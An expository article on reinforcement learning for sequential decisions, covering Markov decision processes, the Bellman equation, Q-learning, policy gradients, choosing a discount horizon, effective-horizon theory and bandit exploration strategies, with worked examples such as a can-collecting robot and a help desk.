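# Reinforcement learning for sequential decisions: exploration, exploitation and optimising the whole sequence

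## What reinforcement learning is and how it learns from experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries something, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores later. Programs trained this way play backgammon and Go at or above the level of the best human players, control the cooling of data centres and, as language models, solve problems in mathematics and programming. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), that the name refers to a kind of problem, the methods that solve it and the research on both, and that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes much confusion.

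Advocates recommend reinforcement learning for sequential decisions because it balances trying new actions against repeating ones that have worked, and because it optimises the whole sequence instead of each step on its own. To judge either claim, we need to know what the learner maximises and what information it gets. A robot that collects soda cans can illustrate both the goal and the information.

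### The parts of the problem

The robot comes from Sutton and Barto's chapter on Markov decision processes. It runs on a battery and roams an office picking up empty cans. The program that makes its high-level decisions is the agent, and everything that responds to those decisions is the environment. The environment includes the office, the people who leave cans there, and even the robot's own battery and arm, because the boundary between agent and environment lies where the agent's control ends.

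At each step the agent observes the state, here just whether the battery is high or low, and picks an action. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also go back to the charger. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low". Some policies assign probabilities to the actions instead of fixing one.

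Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. Searching on a high battery leaves it high half the time and drains it to low the other half. Searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time. When that happens, the robot collects nothing, loses 3 points and comes back from its rescue fully charged. On a low battery, a search therefore earns ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5 on average, a wait earns 1, and a trip to the charger earns 0. An agent that looked only at the next reward would wait, and it would keep waiting forever because waiting does not charge the battery.

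Reinforcement learning sets a different objective, the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on with later ones usually counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can that arrives on the third step counts for 0.81 of a can that arrives on the first. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. For example, one can per step for ever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The horizon is the number of future steps that count in the objective, and it lengthens as γ approaches 1.

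The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. Under "search when high, wait when low", a low battery has a value of 10, the return from collecting one can at every step forever. Under "search when high, recharge when low", its value is 12.4. Recharging earns no immediate reward, but it is the better choice because it leads to a high battery, from which the robot can search. A good agent therefore chooses by long-run value rather than immediate reward.

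### The Bellman equation

A Markov decision process formalises this set-up as a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history makes no difference to those probabilities. Sutton and Barto describe this as a restriction on the state, which has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If the gauge shows "low" both at 20 per cent charge and at 2 per cent, and the risk of a flat battery differs between them, "low" is too coarse to meet the condition.

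Write v∗(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. These best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γ v∗(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state and reward. In words: the value of a state under the best policy equals the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state in which that action leaves the agent. There is one such equation for each state, so the robot has two:

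v∗(high) = the larger of 2 + 0.9 × [½ v∗(high) + ½ v∗(low)] for searching and 1 + 0.9 × v∗(high) for waiting.

v∗(low) = the largest of −0.5 + 0.9 × [½ v∗(high) + ½ v∗(low)] for searching, 1 + 0.9 × v∗(low) for waiting and 0.9 × v∗(high) for recharging.

Only one pair of numbers satisfies both equations, v∗(high) ≈ 13.8 and v∗(low) ≈ 12.4. Putting them back into the second equation gives 11.3 for searching on a low battery, 12.2 for waiting one step and then acting optimally, and 12.4 for recharging. An agent that has these numbers can optimise the whole sequence by looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest total, because v∗ already accounts for everything that comes later.

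Two equations take a few minutes to solve by hand, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its equations would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. An exact solution also requires the probabilities p, which nobody knows for an office full of people. Reinforcement learning methods mostly approximate the solution, using experienced transitions in place of known probabilities.

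### Scores instead of answers

Most machine learning is supervised. A person supplies examples with the correct answers, and the program learns to extend those answers to new cases. If a classifier mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog during training, it learns that the right label was "cat". The robot's agent receives only a score for the action it took, not the correct action. If it waits and receives one can, it learns that waiting brought one can, but not that a search would have brought two or that a trip to the charger would have helped some steps later.

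An agent in this position has to learn which actions are good by trying them, and when outcomes are partly random, it has to try each action many times before its averages are fairly reliable. Its behaviour also determines what data it collects, so an agent that never recharges gets no evidence about recharging, however long it runs.

So the agent has to choose between exploitation and exploration, a choice that does not arise in pure supervised learning. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploration means taking an action to learn what it leads to. Sutton and Barto say that an agent that does only one of the two will fail at its task, and that mathematicians have studied the dilemma for decades without resolving it. The designer therefore has to choose a rule for balancing the two, and the simplest common rule is to take a random action a small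 fraction of the time.

Sutton and Barto distinguish reinforcement learning from other kinds of learning by two features, trial-and-error search and delayed reward. An action may affect the next situation and, through it, every later reward, so the learner has to work out which earlier actions caused a reward that comes at the end. Researchers call this credit assignment.

### How value moves back from a delayed reward

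Q-learning is a classic method for credit assignment. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and choosing the best actions from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, s′. The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return, built from the reward just received and the highest entry for s′. The bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the step size η (eta) sets how much of that difference the agent corrects.

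Kevin Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, works through the update using a corridor of three squares. The agent can move forward or back. Leaving the corridor at the far end earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. We set η to 1, so that each new estimate replaces the old one, and start every entry at zero. We also assume that the agent happens to walk straight to the exit each time.

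On the first pass the agent steps from square 1 to square 2. The reward is 0 and the best entry for square 2 is 0, so the entry for square 1 stays at 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The entry for square 2 stays at 0 for the same reason when the agent steps to square 3. Then the agent leaves the corridor, receives a reward of 1, and sets the entry for "forward" in square 3 to 1. Because the entries for squares 1 and 2 are still 0, the table doesn't yet contain anything about how to get from the entrance to the last square.

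On the second pass, the step out of square 1 again changes nothing. The step out of square 2 now leads to a square with an entry of 1, so square 2's entry becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third pass, the step out of square 1 leads to square 2, whose entry is now 0.9, so square 1's entry becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| After pass | Forward from square 1 | Forward from square 2 | Forward from square 3 |
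|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Further passes don't change these numbers, because they already satisfy the Bellman equation. If the agent later steps back from square 2 to square 1, it records 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for that move. This is lower than the 0.9 for going forward, even though stepping back has no penalty, because the detour delays the reward.

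Value moved back one square per pass here, so a corridor of a hundred squares would need a hundred passes before the first step had any value. The agent can instead wait until the end of a pass and credit each square with the return that followed it. A single pass then yields 0.81, 0.9 and 1. But where chance affects many steps, the return from any one pass can be far from the average, so the agent has to average over many passes. Murphy describes a family of methods between these two, which look ahead some number of steps before they use the values in the table.

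When outcomes depend on chance, a step size of 1 is also unsuitable, because one lucky result would erase everything learned before it. With η = 0.5, the entry for the last square rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over three passes, while the entry for the first square reaches only 0.10. Q-learning is proven to reach the correct values eventually if the agent keeps a full table, shrinks its step size at a suitable rate and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition means that the guarantee requires exploration. The agent need not follow its own best policy while it learns, and it can even learn from records that another policy produced.

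The guarantee no longer holds when there are too many states for a table. Developers then train a neural network to estimate Q, as in the system that outplayed people at many Atari video games in 2015. The network's targets depend on its own estimates, so errors can compound. Murphy gives a well-known example with seven states in which every reward is zero. The correct estimate is therefore zero everywhere, but a simple learner's parameters grow without limit. To counter this problem, the Atari system computed the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network.

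Policy-gradient methods, from which developers take most of their techniques for training language models, adjust the policy directly. The policy, π(a | s), is a network that gives each action a probability. The agent samples an action, observes the return G, and changes the network's parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s), where η sets the step size, b is a baseline, often the average return, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the sampled action more probable. The update therefore makes an action more probable if its return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. Suppose a model gives equal odds to two answers, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and the baseline is the average, 0.5. If the model samples the correct answer, and each answer has a single adjustable score, one update with η = 1 raises that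 answer's probability from 50 to about 62 per cent. In a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of a word. The reward often comes only at the end, when a checker marks the final answer, and the simplest versions then credit every part of the text equally, whether or not it helped the model reach that answer.

### Two senses of "whole"

Another key feature of reinforcement learning, according to Sutton and Barto, is that it considers "the whole problem of a goal-directed agent" in an uncertain environment. Here "whole" refers to the agent rather than to the sequence of decisions. Reinforcement learning starts from a complete agent that has a goal, senses its surroundings, acts on them and copes with uncertainty, all at the same time. Sutton and Barto contrast this with research on isolated abilities, such as work on supervised learning that does not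 specify what the ability is for, or theories of planning that do not address where the planner's predictions come from.

A complete agent can be a small part of a larger system. Sutton and Barto give the example of a program that monitors the charge of a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's control system. The rest of the robot is part of this agent's environment. If the agent's reward depends only on the state of the battery, it may keep the battery in excellent condition even if the robot leaves the cans it is meant to collect.

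Reinforcement learning can optimise a whole sequence of decisions because its objective, the return, adds up rewards over time. Learning from experience and optimising a whole sequence can each occur without the other. The robot that waits for ever on a low battery is a complete agent that senses, acts and learns, but because γ = 0, its objective includes only the next reward. A route planner with a finished map optimises a whole journey without learning from experience.

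Even an objective that covers the whole sequence includes only what the designer put into the reward and the horizon, and the learner only approximates the best policy for it. Sutton and Barto remark that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which played with exceptional skill, may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all possible positions. Those errors would have done little harm because the positions never came up in games against experts. Similar errors would matter a great deal in a setting where mistakes in rare situations have the most serious consequences.

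### The case for experience and the reply from human data

Reinforcement learning does not need correct answers to learn from, so it does not need people to supply them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) base a programme for the whole of AI on this. They argue that imitating people can bring a system to a competent human level but is unlikely to take it far beyond that in important fields. The best human data in mathematics, programming and science is nearly used up, and it does not contain theorems or technologies that have yet to be discovered. An agent's own interaction with the world does not have this limit, because the data improves as the agent does.

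They extend the argument to rewards. If an expert judges an agent's proposal before seeing its results, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They would prefer rewards based on the actual results. In one of their examples, the person who ate the cake reports how it tasted, instead of an expert rating the recipe in advance.

Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

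Both men have since founded companies on the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence. He had long argued that only reinforcement learning could produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion (Jeremy Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders"*). Its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin describe the plan as a learner with no pre-training and no imitation (*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). Sutton moved to his own laboratory in July (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

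One objection is that current systems get most of their knowledge from imitating human data, and Silver and Sutton concede much of this. They write that language models got their breadth from human text, while earlier reinforcement learners that mastered games never moved from simulators with one clear reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. AlphaProof also drew on a hundred thousand human proofs, and The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* adds that it was built on a pre-trained language model.

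The corridor shows why such a start helps so much. The agent can pass value back from a reward only after reaching it at least once. If a task requires twenty choices between two actions and only one sequence succeeds, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. A policy that already imitates people fairly well may succeed once in ten, and reinforcement learning can then improve on it. AlphaProof's thousand-to-one ratio shows where most of its practice came from, but not that the program could have begun without the human proofs. Silver and Sutton report no run without them.

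AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is the best evidence that a learner can start from nothing. It learned by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. But board games have exact rules, unlimited practice and an undisputed winner. According to The Decoder, the main difficulty is generalising beyond such cases, especially to problems without a clear right or wrong answer. It also notes that the reasoning models of the time had improved far more in mathematics than in knowledge or creative work.

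A system can start from human data and then go further by learning from experience, as AlphaProof did. Whether a system can do without human data outside games is still disputed, and Ineffable is betting that it can. The two authors also now seem to differ on where the experience should come from. Huang and Lin write of an agent learning "in a world built to teach it". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about Oak Lab, the company the two men founded, Sutton and Javed argue that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning for as long as it acts.

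## Deciding whether a problem is sequential and how far ahead to look

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to make repeated decisions, and others often need fewer resources. In *Reinforcement Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, Powell (2021) describes a sequential decision problem as one in which decisions alternate with new information, and advises readers to model the problem before they pick a method. By that definition, almost every human enterprise contains such a problem. The case for reinforcement learning depends on a narrower condition, that the agent's actions now change the situations it will face later. A shop that shows each visitor one of two advertisements makes thousands of decisions, but if the choice for one visitor has no effect on who comes next, the shop can optimise each decision separately.

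### Choosing a method

Most cases can be settled by asking whether present actions change later situations, whether anyone knows the dynamics (the probabilities of the next state and reward), and whether the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took.

In some problems, actions don't change later situations. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella finds out whether it rained either way, so they can work out how both choices would have gone. They need only a forecast and a fixed rule, such as "take it if the chance of rain is above 30 per cent". The shop learns only whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, so it has to try both advertisements to compare them. That makes its task a bandit problem, a repeated choice in which an action earns a reward but does not change later options. If the best choice also depends on observed features of each case, the problem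 is a contextual bandit. Murphy gives online advertising and clinical trials as examples. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, treat a contextual bandit as a Markov decision process with a horizon of one step. An agent that already knows the rewards in such a problem loses nothing by looking only at the next one.

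When actions do change later situations, the choice of method depends on whether we know the dynamics and how many states there are. If the dynamics are known and the states are few, a planner can solve the Bellman equations directly, as we did for the can-collecting robot. Go also has known rules, but it has far too many positions for a table, so developers use the rules to build a simulator where a reinforcement learner can practise.

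When the dynamics are unknown, a learner can imitate good demonstrations, but its errors add up over a long task. A learner that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps completes a hundred steps without one only 37 per cent of the time.

| Do actions change later situations? | What the learner has | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| No | The outcome of every option, after the fact | Prediction with a fixed rule |
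| No | The reward of the chosen option only | Bandit method |
| Yes | Dynamics it can compute with | Planning |
| Yes | Good demonstrations, and matching them is enough | Imitation |
| Yes | Only scores for its own actions | Reinforcement learning |

Even in the last row, a simple rule may do as well. Powell gives the example of a warehouse that restocks to an upper level whenever stock falls below a lower one. The manager can tune these two levels in a simulator without estimating the value of any state. Powell argues that a good policy doesn't have to start from the Bellman equation, because the equation can rarely be computed and other kinds of policy often match or beat an approximation to it. He thinks tuned rules are much more common in practice than learned values, though he warns that tuning is hard.

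Whether actions change later situations can also be a matter of judgement. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* describes a system that predicts, among other things, how likely a user is to want a notification and to open the app after receiving it, and then applies a rule to those predictions. But *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) notes that Facebook has also used reinforcement learning to send notifications. A notification sent today may well affect whether the user still pays attention to notifications next month. A system that only predicts clicks doesn't include this effect in its objective, but the effect can still occur.

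*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from video recommendation. A celebrity's face in a thumbnail may predict clicks well at first. Once a recommender acts on that prediction, makers of poor videos add celebrity faces too, and the prediction becomes less accurate. Engineers usually respond by retraining the model on fresh data, which turns a series of one-off predictions into a sequential process, though nobody designed it as one. Gilbert and colleagues want designers who ignore these effects to explain why and say how they will monitor them.

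### Four conditions for deep reinforcement learning

A problem can pass the test and still be a poor candidate. Whittlestone and colleagues list four conditions under which deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses neural networks, works best:

- a well-defined environment, with observations the system can take as input, a specified set of actions and time that passes in discrete steps;
- a clear reward that suits the task, gives enough information to learn from and is hard to game;
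- plenty of data, which means that the agent can act and get feedback easily and quickly;
- a lot of computing power, partly because developers have to train many models to find settings that work.

They added that problems rarely meet all four, and that this was holding back widespread use.

Language models have since made the condition on the environment easier to meet. Any task a model can do by reading and writing text already has observations, actions and steps. Tasks that depend on people's moods or on the state of a hospital ward still need someone to decide what the agent observes. The condition on reward is as restrictive as it was in 2021. A proof checker meets it, which helps to explain why mathematics has been such a productive area, but most work has no equivalent checker.

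Pre-training has eased only part of the data condition. It has reduced the number of attempts an agent needs before its first success, for the reason given earlier with the twenty-choice task, but feedback can still be slow and sparse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that agents that work through many turns often receive one score for the entire run. It cites an experiment in which agents with such sparse feedback fell into repetitive, safe behaviour. If a task takes a day, each copy of the agent gets at most one such score a day, so developers need many copies or a faster simulator. Computing power is also still a constraint, as AlphaProof's hundred million generated proofs suggest, although it is the one condition that developers can meet directly by spending money.

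### A daily prompt

If a problem is sequential, the designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should look. Suppose an app can send each user a daily prompt. On a day with a prompt, the user generates a reward of 1.2 and then leaves for good with probability 0.02. On a day without one, the reward is 1.0 and the probability of leaving is 0.01.

Let r be the daily reward and p the probability of leaving. A user who is present today earns the app r, and is present tomorrow with probability 1 − p, when the problem looks exactly the same. The value V of a present user under a fixed policy therefore satisfies V = r + γ(1 − p)V, which gives

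V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.9, the value of prompting is 1.2/0.118 = 10.2 and the value of not prompting is 1/0.109 = 9.2. With γ = 0.99, the values are 1.2/0.0298 = 40.3 and 1/0.0199 = 50.3, so not prompting becomes the better policy. The two values are equal when γ = 0.2/0.208, or about 0.96. The table gives 1/(1 − γ) as a rough measure of the horizon.

| Discount factor per day | Rough horizon | Value with prompts | Value without prompts |
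|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.96 | 25 days | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 40.3 | 50.3 |
| 1 | no limit | 60 | 100 |

The users are the same in every row. With enough data about them, the designer could estimate r and p to any accuracy, but could not determine the right γ, because γ, which sets the horizon, represents how much the designer cares about later rewards.

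The usual justifications for discounting don't remove this choice. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours quicker success, and Murphy notes that 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. In the app, p already covers users who leave, so lowering γ to allow for departures would count them twice. That leaves γ to express only a preference about time. A company that discounts money at 10 per cent a year should use a daily γ of about 0.9997, which makes a user worth about 59 with prompts and 97 without. A team that has to show results within two weeks behaves as if γ were about 0.93, and it will send the prompts.

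The extra 0.2 shows up on the first day, but the higher chance of leaving is harder for the team to see. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 and a 2 per cent chance of leaving, an experiment needs about 2,300 daily observations under each policy. Even that is enough only if prompts drive people away at once, not through irritation that builds up over months.

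In a post reproduced as *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook's data scientists describe a slow effect in an experiment where some users received only a few notifications. Usage gradually recovered over the year the experiment ran and ended higher than with the normal number of notifications. This is the company's own account of one product, but it shows that whether an effect is positive or negative can depend on how long one measures it.

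Changing what a model predicts about the next step can sometimes fix a problem without planning over months. A model that predicts clicks can send notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway, which changes nothing. On Instagram, Meta (2022) replaced such a model with one that estimated how much difference each notification made. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

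### What a long horizon costs

A designer who cares about the distant future can set γ close to 1, but this makes learning harder for several separate reasons.

Looking further ahead makes credit assignment harder because more actions could have caused any given reward. If an agent makes 200 decisions and then receives a single score, the score doesn't show which ones mattered. The problem is worse when the agent's actions affect people who change slowly. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a single recommendation may shift a user's interests so little that the effect is hard to learn, even if many such shifts add up.

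Returns also vary more as γ rises. In the app without prompts, one user's discounted return at γ = 0.9 averages 9.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8, about a fifth of the mean. At γ = 0.99 the standard deviation is 29 against a mean of 50, and with no discounting it is almost as large as the mean, because some users leave in the first week and others stay for a year. The learner then needs data from more users to get an equally reliable average. How much the variance grows depends on the problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns against assuming that the variance of a policy-gradient update rises by a fixed multiple with the horizon, because it also depends on the baseline and on which sequences the policy tends to produce.

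Q-learning updates its estimates before the full return is known, but errors can build up from one estimate to the next. If every update is too high by a small amount e, the estimate for the current state is too high by e + γe + γ²e + …, or e/(1 − γ). An error of 0.1 per update becomes 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

When the goal is distant, the values of a good and a bad action can also be very close. In a longer version of the corridor from the previous section, stepping back from a square fifty moves from the exit wastes two moves. At γ = 0.9, the values of stepping forward and stepping back differ by only 0.001, so slight noise in the estimates can reverse their order. The longer horizon at γ = 0.99 widens the difference to 0.012, which is still small.

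*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) explains that an agent still has to learn a policy even when its values are perfect. The best first move towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of everything in between, and a network may struggle to represent that relationship. One response is to give the agent nearer subgoals (see the section on splitting tasks).

Training on distant goals can even make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained simulated robots from recorded data to reach goals at various distances, then tested them with a perfect planner that gave them only nearby goals. Policies trained by imitation did much worse when their training goals were distant. The drop was smaller with reinforcement learning and depended on the training objective. The researchers suggest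 that a policy trained on distant goals learns to pay less attention to all goals, including nearby ones, because a distant goal gives little information about what to do now. If a robot has to move three objects, for example, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. The result counts against using imitation for long tasks unless somebody can break them into shorter ones.

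### Are long horizons inherently harder?

These difficulties might be inherent in the problem or might come only from the methods in common use. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal formalised the question by asking how many episodes a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. They scaled the total reward of every episode to lie between 0 and 1 so that tasks of different lengths could be compared fairly, and conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the horizon H.

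Wang and colleagues proved them wrong by showing that, with a finite table of states and actions, the number of episodes needs to grow only with powers of log H, where H is the number of steps per episode. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 triples log H. Their algorithm records what happened after each action in each state and reuses those records to simulate episodes under policies it has never run. Total experience still grows with H because longer episodes contain more steps. The bound also rises with the fifth power of the number of states, and the algorithm has to compare a set of policies whose size is exponential in a power of the numbers of states and actions.

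Later work removed the horizon altogether. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, bound the regret, which is the reward lost compared with always having followed the best policy. For S states, A actions and K episodes, their bound is of the order of

√(SAK) + S⁸A³

apart from logarithmic factors that do not involve H. The first term matches the regret that no algorithm can avoid in a contextual bandit with S contexts. In the long run, then, sequential problems of this kind are no harder to learn than bandits.

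With 10 states and 2 actions, however, the second term is 800 million. An episode can lose at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has played more than 800 million episodes. The result also requires dynamics that stay the same at every step. If they can change from step to step, there is more to learn in a longer episode, and regret generally has to grow with √H. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends this line of research to linear models, where the number of features replaces the number of states.

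So length alone does not make a problem hard for the best possible learner. But most practical systems explore largely at random, and in the worst case the number of attempts they need grows exponentially with the number of steps. If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward and each step offers A actions, the learner may have to try nearly all Aᵀ sequences. Yet such systems often succeed on tasks with long horizons. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) set out to explain why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*.

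They took 155 deterministic environments, mostly short versions of video games, and listed every state and transition, in some cases more than 100 million states. This let them compute the exact value of each action if the player acts randomly from then on. In 104 of the 155, picking the action with the highest value at every step was optimal. PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

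They used this finding to build a measure of difficulty. It is based on an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m rounds of random play, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. The algorithm repeats this at every step, so with A possible actions and T steps it uses T²Aᵏm steps of experience. The effective horizon H (a different quantity from the episode length above) is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which the algorithm works, so the experience needed is T²Aᴴ steps. For example, if there are three actions and the smallest value comes from k = 1 and m = 81, H is 1 + 4 = 5.

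When only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. When every correct action earns an immediate reward, the effective horizon is close to 1. It stays close to 1 if those rewards arrive together at the end, because a player who starts with a correct action and then acts randomly still scores higher on average than one who starts with a wrong action. Delay by itself is therefore less of an obstacle than getting no reward for partial success.

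For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the player has three actions, the worst-case formula predicts that learning takes about 10²⁵ steps of experience. Using the effective horizon, which is at most 10.2, lowers the prediction to under 200 million. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the environments PPO solved, the experience it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with predictions from the effective horizon and 0.24 with those from the worst-case formula.

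The pattern persists when the environments are partly random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the same environments by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of them, an agent could get at least 95 per cent of the best return by choosing the action that was best under random play.

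These are games and small grid worlds with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. Computing the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment, but a designer can still use the idea by running a random or existing policy many times and checking whether better first moves lead to visibly better average results. If they do, the task may be quite learnable even if it is long, but if every run scores zero, even a fairly short task may not be learnable.

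### How a wrong horizon shows itself

An agent with too short a horizon skips steps whose benefits come only later. Gilbert and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. If the horizon is too long, the car may crawl far below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles ahead. In both cases, the car may be following the best policy for the objective it was given.

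A fixed limit on episode length prevents the agent from finding longer solutions, however long it trains. *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) applies PPO to an algebra problem in which the agent must simplify an expression through a series of permitted moves. With a limit of 200 moves, the agent cannot solve an expression that needs 201. Raising the limit makes those solutions reachable but can slow training considerably. If many successful episodes end just under the limit, that suggests the limit is too low.

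In a live product, the typical sign of a horizon that is too short is a measure that improves during the test and declines over the following months. A horizon that is too long more often shows up during training, as value estimates that keep drifting or results that differ widely between repeated runs. A poor step size or too little exploration can cause the same symptoms, so they are weak evidence on their own.

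A better check is to solve a small version of the problem exactly at several discount factors and see where the best action changes. With a low battery, the can-collecting robot should recharge if γ is above 2/3 and wait for cans if it is below. If the exact solution at the chosen γ behaves badly, the horizon or the reward is wrong, and more training won't fix it. If only the trained agent behaves badly, the designer should look for the fault in the learning.

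## Choosing how to explore when decisions do not affect one another

Exploration is easiest to study in a bandit problem, where the agent's actions do not change its later options. Suppose a help desk has two standard replies to a common fault. Reply A fixes the fault for 60 per cent of callers and reply B for 50 per cent, but nobody at the desk knows either figure. Each caller gets one reply and reports whether it worked. The result does not affect the next caller's fault, so the desk's only reason to send the reply that currently looks worse is to learn more about it.

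### Regret and the cost of never exploring

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best action, as

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the option chosen in round t. At the help desk, every caller who gets reply B adds 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the regret. Sending B to 10,000 callers costs 1,000 fixes. The formula uses true success rates, so a lucky run with B doesn't reduce the regret. The desk can't calculate its own regret, because it doesn't know those rates, but researchers can use the measure to compare methods in proofs and simulations.

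Researchers mostly look at how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing at a steady average rate.

Pure exploitation, which computer scientists call the greedy algorithm, always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose the desk tries each reply once and then follows this algorithm. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails and B works. A's average is then 0. B has worked once, so its average can fall but never reach 0, and the desk always sends B from then on. The desk can also settle on B after other starts. For example, if both replies fail and the desk breaks ties at random, it settles permanently on whichever reply works first, which is B 45 per cent of the time. That raises the probability of settling on B to at least 0.29.

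The unlucky start alone reduces fixes by an average of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per caller, or 200 after 10,000 callers and 20,000 after a million. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that the greedy algorithm generally has regret proportional to T because, as in this example, it can underestimate the best option after one trial and never try it again.

### Four ways to explore

**Explore-then-commit** tries each option N times and then uses the one with the higher average for all remaining rounds. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) traces it to a method that the statistician Herbert Robbins published in 1952. For the help desk the expected regret is

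0.1 × N + 0.1 × (T − 2N) × (probability that B looks better after N trials each)

With 10,000 callers and N = 100, B looks better about 7.7 per cent of the time, and the regret is about 85. Raising N to 300 cuts the risk to 0.7 per cent and the regret to 36. At N = 1,000 the desk almost never picks the wrong reply, but the trials alone produce a regret of 100.

The best N depends on the gap between the replies, which the desk doesn't know. Slivkins derives a rule that works for any gap by balancing the loss during the trials against the loss from a wrong choice afterwards. For two options, it sets N to about T^(2/3) × (ln T)^(1/3). That means 970 trials of each reply for 10,000 callers, with a loss of 97 during the trials, and 24,000 trials of each for a million callers, with a loss of 2,400.

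**Epsilon-greedy** spreads its exploration over the whole run. With probability ε (epsilon) it picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best average. If ε is always 0.1, one caller in ten gets a random reply and half of those get B. The desk loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 fixes per caller, or 50 after 10,000 callers and 5,000 after a million. It also loses some early on, while its averages are unreliable. Most of the 5,000 is waste, because the desk keeps testing B long after it has enough results to tell that B is worse.

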